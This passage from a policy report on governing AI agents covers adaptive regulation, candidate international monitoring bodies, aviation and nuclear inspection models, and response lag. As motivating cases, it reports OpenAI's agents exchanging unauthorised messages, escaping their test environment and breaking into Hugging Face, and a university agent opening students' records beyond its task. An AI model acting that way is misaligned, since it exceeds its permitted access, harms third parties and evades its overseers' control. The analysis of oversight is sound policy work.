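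The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident shows the dilemma on a small scale, because staff noticed odd behaviour in May but had clear evidence only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A rule that paused training after any unauthorised message between agents, until a named person had reviewed the message, might have prevented the intrusion, but it might also have stopped training many times unnecessarily. OpenAI's published account doesn't show how often such harmless oddities occur, so nobody outside the company can calculate the false-alarm rate.

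Regulators can reduce the dilemma by requiring less evidence for measures that are easy to reverse. A single suspicious log could justify a two-day pause, while a permanent ban would need repeated tests and an appeal. This works less well when the developer's action is irreversible. Developers can't recall copies of an open-weight model after publishing it, so regulators have to decide before release, using whatever evidence they have.

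They also know little about which responses work. The United Nations report counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A regulator that requires purchasing agents to get human approval should therefore check whether losses fall, perhaps by introducing the rule in some regions a few months earlier than in others.

### Objections to adaptive rules

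Companies need to know what the law allows. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) says precise rules make this easier, as when drivers look up a speed limit before they set out. A rule that may change next year is harder to plan around, and McCray and colleagues speculate that firms prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing. Regulators also have reason to resist changing rules, because reviews take money from new work and reversing a decision can make them look weak.

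A published trigger makes rule changes fairly predictable. The developer of a purchasing agent would know that 16 breaches lead to compulsory approval, and could run the test itself beforehand. Companies in Singapore, where the government has named no trigger, have less information to plan with. Notice periods also help, although a six-month wait like the Montreal Protocol's would be far too long if an agent were already emptying customers' accounts.

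Capture by the industry is a more serious danger. Developers hold most of the data and employ many of the people who understand it, and every review gives them another chance to lobby. Those who sell monitoring also have an interest in it. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga's *Agile AI governance* recommends policies that adjust at predefined thresholds, and cites a product from Cognizant, where Banifatemi works, as an example of continuous monitoring. Expert bodies can have conflicts of interest too. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN has acknowledged such conflicts over its AI panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

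Separating assessment from decision-making, as all five US programmes do, makes it harder for a company to influence both. The company can still influence the decision itself, as the dispute over the DC-10's doors showed. Publishing the test results would help, because the public could then see if a regulator ignored 16 breaches.

Adaptive rules also move power from legislatures to officials. In the United States, agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), some AI rules could fall under exceptions for military matters, foreign affairs or emergencies. A legislature can keep control by setting a range. For example, it might let the regulator move the purchasing threshold anywhere between one order in 100 and one in 1,000, and require a new law to go outside that range. The EU's three-month period for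 objections has a similar purpose. International adjustments are harder to reconcile with democracy, because a country that loses a vote under the Montreal Protocol is still bound by the result.

A rule that is easy to tighten may be just as easy to loosen. Some of the US air pollution reviews ended in weaker limits, which is reasonable if the evidence justifies them but not if the only reason is industry complaints. Lawmakers can loosen ordinary laws too, as the EU's did when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by amending the Act.

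Regulators can make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The purchasing trigger does this by imposing the restriction after one bad test and lifting it only after two good ones in a row. This caution would burden some developers who had already fixed their agents. A repaired agent that broke its limits only once in 1,000 orders, well below the threshold, would still fail at least one of the two tests about a third of the time.

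## Which international body could do the monitoring

The trigger for purchasing agents needed a laboratory to run the tests and a regulator to act on the results. An international system would also have to assess the science and collect incident reports. Proposals often give all four functions to one organisation, although the functions need different members and kinds of access.

Scientists can assess published research without a developer's permission, but governments have to trust them. Testing requires access to the model, often before release and under confidentiality agreements, and few teams can do it well. Incident reports have to come from wherever agents cause harm, including countries with no leading developer, as Australia's Medicare breach showed. Enforcement requires legal power over companies, which only governments and the EU now have.

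Combining these functions in one body can make each of them harder to perform. A developer has less reason to report a near miss to a body that can fine it. For the same reason, American aviation lets pilots report to NASA instead of their regulator. Testing can also conflict with scientific assessment, because a laboratory that sees trade secrets has to withhold much of what it learns, and a scientific panel loses credibility if nobody can check its evidence.

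### What the existing bodies can see

Four bodies already do part of the work. None of them can compel a company to hand over a document or change a product.

| Body | Main function | Members | Access to unpublished data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Assesses science | 40 experts from all five UN regions | No right to any | Annual report, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | Assesses science | Over 100 experts from more than 30 countries | No right to any | Annual report, with occasional updates |
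| Network of national AI institutes | Compares and improves tests | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Only through members' own agreements with developers | Joint exercises, at no fixed interval |
| OECD | Collects companies' reports and tracks incidents in the press | 38 countries, most of them rich | Only what companies choose to report | Company reports as they arrive, with periodic analysis |

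The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel has a three-year remit and that its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

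In August, Tanner and colleagues listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as subjects for the Panel's coming briefs. The first brief instead covered the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The Panel can therefore respond to events. But it relied on disclosures by the companies and METR, so it would have had nothing to assess in June, when OpenAI's agents were already exchanging messages.

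The Dialogue is poorly placed to turn the Panel's findings into new rules. According to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), it doesn't negotiate, and the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, the Panel will continue after the Dialogue it was meant to inform has ended.

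The International AI Safety Report covers much of the same ground. Its experts published the 2026 edition in February, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated groups.

The national AI institutes come closest to doing the testing. Members of their network, which began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, have run joint exercises on how to test agents. Some can also examine models before release. The US institute made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The network can make members' tests more alike, but each agreement is between one government and one company, so belonging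 to the network doesn't give a country access to the models. Kenya, a founding member, can't examine an unreleased American model just because the US institute can.

The OECD's system for classifying incidents is more useful for this purpose than its voluntary company reports, and other countries could adopt it. They would still lack a channel for sending one another incident reports, which is the largest gap among the four functions. Two groups already assess the science, and a few countries can test advanced models.

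### The proposals of 2026

Before the G7's June summit in Évian, France, Kenddrick Chan, Chris Alden and Corneliu Bjola proposed to its leaders that their governments accept one another's safety assessments of high-risk agents before deployment and share reports of agent incidents in critical sectors. The shared reports would be the basis for a joint early-warning system.

Countries that accept one another's assessments avoid repeating work. If Canada had tested an agent that helps to run a power grid, Japan wouldn't have to test it again. But developers could then choose the most lenient laboratory. Suppose six countries' laboratories catch 80% of dangerous agents and the seventh's catches 40%. If every developer goes to the seventh, all seven countries will rely on tests that catch only 40%. Chan, Alden and Bjola also singled out cyber defence and military decision support, where governments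 are probably least willing to show one another their systems.

The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. They discussed incident sharing, but Tanner and colleagues record no agreement on either request. The leaders' texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process, under which companies report to the OECD.

In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on 21 September, the date of the Panel's brief on the incident. That month, President Trump convened a group of executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according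 to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and did not include Sakana AI. The later text also added "verification" to its list of subjects that need quick results.

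The signatories promise to develop common tests, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a shared public repository. Developers promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is the most useful promise for agents, because it covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. The promises on independent testing and incidents are weaker. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without changing anything. The signatories see value in strengthening existing arrangements for incidents and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

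According to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Google's absence leaves a large gap because nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. That criticism seems fair, since the declaration sets no shared risk limits, but it may still help the institutes compare results.

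On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries also need common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

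Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The Dialogue's last scheduled session is six months before the deadline, and governments can't negotiate a text there. Camelli and de Mooij proposed using the first two sessions to prepare a "roadmap" with annexes that governments could then negotiate. One annex would set out a common way to evaluate advanced models, and another would include templates for accepting other countries' assessments. For the longer term, they suggested comparing a council, a committee of existing UN agencies and an observatory. An observatory would be closest to a monitor, but it would still need a source of unpublished data.

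**The Manchester Compact.** Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office set out these principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which also promises that Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

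The compact has two practical advantages. The G20 is much smaller than the UN but still includes both main AI powers, the United States and China, along with the EU and the African Union. Britain is also offering its institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that can't yet test models themselves. The latest budget provides another £500 million for testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services, although the Prime Minister's Office doesn't say how much is for testing. The principles don't specify who would do the checking or what would happen to a developer that refused.

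Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published on 8 December 2026, is the most practical plan for incidents. The company asks governments to agree on common categories and information fields for incidents, name a contact point in each country, set up secure channels and practise their response together. It would separate compulsory reports of critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses. It also supports accepting foreign assessments, but only when their requirements and methods are equivalent, which would reduce the problem of lenient laboratories.

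Common fields save a lot of work. If 20 countries each used a different form, they would need to reconcile 190 pairs. With one common form, each country would only have to convert its own to that form. In the Medicare case, once OpenAI had recognised the breach, it could have told an American contact point, which would have passed the report to its Australian counterpart.

Microsoft's five recommendations include legal limits on the most dangerous abilities and compulsory government evaluation of the most advanced models, according to Giella (2026) in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*. Microsoft, itself a developer and cloud provider, wants governments to build on standards the industry is already developing. That would save time, but it would also give large companies a head start in meeting the rules. An incident form would give them less of an advantage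 than a test standard would.

### How aviation auditors get access

Guterres names aviation and nuclear energy as industries that earned trust because governments held companies to account. Both have international monitoring, but aviation auditors and nuclear inspectors get access in different ways.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits the national authorities that oversee airlines, airports and air traffic. It doesn't license the airlines itself. Its continuous monitoring works roughly as follows:

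1. Each country answers several hundred standard questions about its oversight and keeps the answers up to date. One might be whether its inspectors have the legal power to enter an airline's premises.
2. ICAO uses the answers and other safety information to decide which countries to examine and when.
3. Auditors visit the authority, interview staff and check whether licences, inspection records and follow-up work match the answers.
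4. ICAO calculates the share of applicable questions that the country has satisfied. A country with satisfactory answers to 480 of 600 would score 80%.
5. The country submits a plan to correct the problems. If it leaves a serious safety concern unresolved, ICAO makes the concern public.

Countries accept this because they want their aircraft to fly abroad. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, they recognise one another's certificates and licences that meet minimum international standards, so poor oversight in one country affects every country its airlines fly to. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other governments can refuse it entry. After auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Later that year, the United States barred them from starting new US services.

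The same arrangement would suit the G7 proposal, because a country that accepts foreign assessments needs to know whether the foreign laboratory is competent. It would also avoid many disputes over trade secrets, because an auditor could check whether a regulator has the power to demand an agent's logs, and has ever used it, without reading the logs. An audit of California in early 2026 could have found that its reporting threshold would miss an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, though it wouldn't have found the agents' messages.

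AI, like aviation, depends on foreign markets. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market, and a group of large economies that did the same would have considerable influence. But aviation had agreed standards and national authorities long before ICAO began its audits. The first audits, in 1996, were voluntary and confidential, and they became compulsory in 1999, more than half a century after the Convention. Most countries have no authority responsible for agents that an international body could audit.

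### How nuclear inspectors get access

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) go into nuclear facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The main exporters generally refuse to supply countries that don't accept inspection. More than 180 countries have inspection agreements with the IAEA.

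A country first declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, put seals and cameras where it is stored, and return to see whether the amounts still agree:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then have 110 kg. If inspectors measure 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The gap could be measurement error, and it is below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, but the plant would have to explain it.

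This method can't find a plant that the country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. During visits under the protocol, countries can restrict what inspectors see, for example by covering sensitive equipment, as long as inspectors can still verify what they came to check.

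Computer chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, which makes them AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, though not a good one. A data centre running 10,000 AI chips for 30 days would use 7.2 million chip-hours. If the developer could account for only 6.5 million, an inspector would have reason to ask about the other 700,000.

But the accounts could balance even when something had gone badly wrong. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers, in tests the company had started, so a count of chip-hours might have shown nothing unusual. Accounting is also less likely to reveal the theft of a model than the theft of plutonium, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original. Counting chips would help most with detecting a secret training run, and much less with monitoring what agents do afterwards.

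The rules on sensitive equipment are a more useful model. An AI inspector could ask whether an agent had left its test environment, and the developer could provide the relevant logs without revealing its training methods. The inspector would need the right to report that the material was insufficient, much as METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its assessment.

The largest difference is in who has to accept inspection. The treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and lets them choose which civilian facilities to open. This made some sense when the aim was to stop other countries from getting weapons. But the United States and China together have 90% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to UN News' *'The science is here'*, so an AI agreement with the same exemptions would leave out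 the countries that matter most.

The IAEA depends on governments to enforce its findings. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors could report that they had lost access, which was useful, but they couldn't regain it.

Bengio has compared international agreement on AI to the management of nuclear risks, because he thinks every country now has a rational interest in such an agreement. The comparison is useful for explaining why rival countries might agree, since the United States and the Soviet Union made nuclear agreements while they remained enemies, but it is much less useful for deciding how inspections should work.

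### Secrets, rivals and countries without developers

The prospects for cooperation between the United States and China on monitoring are mixed at best. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and each government is building its own group of partners. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, but none was Western and few were African. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said it was more about appearances than clear commitments. The US-led Pax Silica initiative, which concerns supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories by the end of June. Participants in the discussion also warned that the two countries could adopt different standards for agents.

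The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (2026) names this rivalry as one of two obstacles to a UN role. The other is that private companies, which also compete with one another, hold most of the technology. A treaty between governments would therefore not give a monitor access unless each government also had power over its own developers. A promise from the developers would not guarantee access either, because their government may forbid them to share a model or a test result.

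Some cooperation still looks possible. Chinese AI law shares risk categories with the international safety reports, and a Chinese government research institute has invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. Participants in the same discussion suggested starting with narrow subjects, such as incidents involving open-weight models or reports of AI risks in finance. Both governments would have reason to want to know if criminals were using an open-weight model against their banks, and neither would have to reveal its most advanced work.

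National security makes the results of general testing harder to share. Under a US executive order signed in June, officials use a classified process to decide which advanced models the government's voluntary access scheme covers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the scheme, while the department that includes the US testing institute is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the scheme will connect to the institute's tests. Foreign testers have little chance of seeing the scheme's results if even the US institute might not see them.

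Some of this secrecy is justified. A report that explains how an agent can break into a power grid could help someone do it, so sending it to 193 governments would be reckless. Participants in the discussion suggested separating what the public should see from what only institutions and evaluators should receive. In the power grid example, the public could learn that the agent had failed a test, grid operators could learn which systems to repair, and only the testers would keep the full method.

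Most countries have no leading AI developer and little say in how AI is governed. Camelli and de Mooij cite estimates that 118 countries are outside existing international AI governance initiatives and that more than 150 have no AI computing hubs. In written submissions to the UN for the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

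A monitor can't treat this as a distraction from safety, because it would need hospitals, banks and ministries in those countries to report incidents, and some of them lack staff who could recognise one. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed shared regional pools of computing power and stronger institutions to manage risks. The shared computing power would mainly help countries to use AI, but stronger institutions could also give a monitor better reports. Countries are also concerned about access to models. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members sought reassurance that they could keep using American models. Those countries have a reason to want a say in decisions that can cut them off.

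### A small club or a universal body

The best argument for a small club is that it could begin with people who already know how to do the work. Britain, Canada, Japan, France and the EU belong to the institute network, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Paris Call. A club could agree on a common incident form, test the same agent in several laboratories and keep dangerous findings secret. Even Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, accept that the G7 and OECD can move faster on technical standards.

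Such a club would be useful even without the United States or China, because it could test products sold in its markets and investigate harm to its citizens. But it couldn't compel an American developer to reveal what happens during training in the United States, which would leave a large gap in what it could monitor. China would also have little reason to accept standards written by its rivals, and might ask its partners to adopt different ones.

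The case for a universal body is strongest for incident reports and scientific advice. Victims can be anywhere, so a warning system limited to rich countries would leave some of them out. Governments are also more likely to believe findings they dislike if they helped choose the experts. And only the UN brings together every country that regulates AI, including those that will be affected by systems built elsewhere. But its 193 member governments can take years to agree, especially on money or inspection, and one of the two main AI powers can refuse to cooperate.

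These cases conflict less once the functions are separated. Testing can start in a few laboratories, since adding 180 countries that can't test a model wouldn't improve the results. Incident reporting should be open to every country from the beginning, because one contact point and a common form cost little. The Panel already gives every country the same scientific assessment. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

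The main danger is that a club which promises to open later never does. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in 1987, and every UN member had ratified it by 2009. It grew partly because members restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stayed outside and, from 1990, paid into a fund that helped poorer countries comply. A club for AI could make access to its markets depend on independent testing, and pay for laboratories and incident teams in countries that joined. The Paris Call contains neither measure, so countries lose little by staying outside, and signing brings poorer countries little help.

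## How quickly governance can respond

A monitor with the right members and good access could still publish its findings too late for anyone to use them. In 2011 Gary Marchant, an American law professor, called the growing gap between new technologies and the rules for them the "pacing problem". Acting earlier doesn't simply solve it. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In its first week with a purchasing agent, the candle firm could switch agents in an afternoon, but it has not yet seen the agent fail. After two years it knows the agent's faults, but it may no longer employ anyone who can do the purchasing. The UN Panel's "evidence dilemma" is much the same problem.

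### The parts of a response lag

Response lag is the time between a change in what agents can do and a change in the rules or practice that govern them. Its four stages are detection, assessment, decision and implementation. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, detection took 69 days, from the first unauthorised message on 12 May until OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. The Panel's assessment appeared two months later. In early December the European Commission was reportedly still preparing to open formal investigations, so its decision stage had barely begun. The lag also depends on whose response is measured, since OpenAI began stopping the tests a day before it made the connection.

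If an ability doubles every *D* months and the response takes *L* months, the ability grows during the lag by a factor of

$$\text{growth} = 2^{L/D}$$

The UN Panel's range for the doubling time of agents' time horizons on certain software tasks is four to seven months.

| Response lag | Growth if *D* is 7 months | Growth if *D* is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
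| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

A government that responds slowly needs a more accurate forecast than one that responds quickly. The choice of doubling time hardly matters with a two-month lag, but with a 24-month lag the two estimates of growth differ by a factor of six, and METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months would give growth of about 100 times.

None of these numbers measures risk, which also depends on an agent's permissions, its safeguards and how many people use it. An agent that can complete tasks 64 times as long isn't therefore 64 times as dangerous. Risk can also rise in jumps. If breaking into a bank takes a skilled person 20 hours, an agent whose horizon grows from one hour to eight may still be unable to do it, but growth from 16 hours to 24 could make it able to.

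The trend may also change. The Panel expects that shortages of energy and good data could constrain growth, as Le Poidevin reported. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that progress could accelerate rapidly if AI automates AI research. The formula assumes that neither happens during the lag, which is much safer to assume over two months than over five years.

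### Five years for the EU AI Act

The EU took 63 months to get from a proposed law to the power to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and national governments reach a political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
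| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |

At a seven-month doubling time, 63 months is nine doublings, or growth of about 500 times. Implementation alone took 24 months, so even if parliament had passed the law immediately, the growth in the bottom row of the growth table would have occurred before the law took effect.

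The delay also had benefits. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and they added such rules before the final agreement. If the EU had passed the original text within a year, it would have had to amend the law almost at once. The long procedure also meant that an elected parliament and most national governments consented to the Act, and that companies had years of notice. But the procedure ended too early for lawmakers to consider today's agents, and the high-risk duties have still not begun.

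### Two months for a scientific brief

The Panel published its brief 62 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. This was quick for a group of 40 scientists from around the world, especially since METR's investigation had been public for only about four weeks.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York, and plans to post updated versions. Working quickly probably also narrowed the brief's scope. Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel chose this incident first, and why it treated the breach as a problem of agents when it could have been a familiar failure of secure design. A slower study could have tested that alternative by comparing several incidents, including some without agents. Publishing early and correcting later seems reasonable for a non-binding assessment, though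 it would be riskier for a law.

### Three days for an American restriction

Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and did so that night. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

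The government made and implemented the decision about as fast as governments can. The full lag may have been longer than three days, since officials could have known about the models before the launch. The department lifted the restrictions after reviewing its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the review showed that the concerns were exaggerated or whether Anthropic had addressed them. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government can act quickly, but weak evidence about whether it acted correctly.

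The greatest harm was to legal certainty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their AI users' nationality. Four days before the order, Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) had criticised the administration's new executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework that followed from the executive order. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Some people in the industry wanted to return to the previous administration's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond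 to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

Foreign customers and their governments had no say, although they lost access too. Some of these problems are avoidable. A government can restrict a model the same day and still publish its criteria, its reasons and an end date for the restriction.

### Thirteen years for autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts now have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

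The conference works by consensus, so no country has to follow a weapons rule it rejected, but one determined country can hold up the rest. Countries have stronger reasons to protect their weapons programmes than to hide a faulty AI purchasing agent, so an agreement on incident reports would probably take less time than the talks suggest.

The four responses began and ended at different stages, so their lags aren't directly comparable. The quick ones came from an advisory panel and a department using powers it already had, both of which needed few other people to agree. The slow ones needed many governments to agree on something new. An international monitor should be able to work as fast as the Panel, but its members would then have to give somebody the power to act on its findings before an emergency.

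### Speeding up governance

AI could shorten detection and assessment considerably. Software could sort the 70,000 messages and files from the OpenAI incident in hours, compared with about 29 working weeks for a human reader. People would still have to check the results. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of the items, checking the 700 false alarms at ten minutes each would take about three working weeks.

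Faster analysis shortens only detection and assessment. Suppose a 24-month lag consists of three months of detection, five of assessment, ten of decision and six of implementation. If AI cuts the time for detection and assessment by three-quarters, the total falls to 18 months. At a four-month doubling time, growth during the lag would fall from 64-fold to 23-fold. This is a useful gain, but reaching agreement and changing products would still take 16 of the 18 months.

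AI also can't analyse records that nobody kept. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026), an essay by an AI auditor, describes a university whose agent was supposed to answer general questions but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers found this in the access logs and fixed it without making an official record. August learned of it only because the university had volunteered for an audit. She proposes registering the most advanced models before deployment, reporting incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and auditing test environments as well as products. She argues that none of this requires anyone to slow down.

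People inside the companies could speed up detection further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators would also need a direct way to reach someone who could stop the tests, since the warning signs that OpenAI's own staff noticed in May did not lead to action. Amodei also notes that the White House has taken steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China. If both countries use it, the hotline could save days or weeks when an agent from one damages systems in the other.

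### Writing rules that need less updating

The computing thresholds in EU and Californian law are likely to become outdated quickly. As training methods improve, models below a threshold can do what only models above it could do before, so somebody has to keep revising the thresholds. Triggers agreed in advance reduce this work, but somebody still has to choose good indicators.

A duty lasts longer when it is triggered by an event. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. If they train twice as many models, they have to do twice as many assessments, without any new legislation. This works only if the assessors keep their tests up to date.

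A rule worded in terms of its purpose also lasts longer, but tends to be harder to apply. The candle firm's rule that a person must approve any order above $200 will need changing as prices rise. A rule that the agent must never spend more than the firm can afford to lose would last for decades, but neither the agent nor an inspector could easily tell whether an order broke it. Much of the delay would then come from interpreting the rule instead of writing it.

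The same difficulty affects a more serious proposal from Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He has an obvious interest in this, given what happened to his company in June, but the proposal is sound. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving governments this power, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he doubts that they can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. A permanent law with an "unacceptable risk" test would never need amending, but every major decision under it could lead to a long argument.

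### Slowing development

Growth during the lag depends only on the ratio of the lag (*L*) to the doubling time (*D*), so slower development can help regulators as much as faster government. With a 24-month lag and a four-month doubling time, growth is 64-fold. Either cutting the lag to 12 months or lengthening the doubling time to eight months would reduce it to eightfold.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow improvements in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted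 the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his passage on the delay.

The AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the delayed run can use methods improved by six more weeks of work. A delay may still erase much of one company's lead while hardly affecting when the industry reaches a given ability. The estimate also doesn't show whether the delay achieved its purpose. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay was worthwhile even if it postponed nothing.

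Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models in the first 14 days after training. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. The table shows estimates of how far these waiting periods would delay three milestones if companies observed them throughout.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
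| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The first two rows are Lifland's medians, which he describes as highly uncertain. The last row comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm his. They say the effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They also point out that Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" in his September essay, far more than his proposal would deliver. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise inadequate and wants companies to stop.

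Even four months is useful to a regulator, though. The Panel produced its brief in half that time, and a government with a plan ready could do a lot, but four months is far too short to pass a new law on the EU's timetable.

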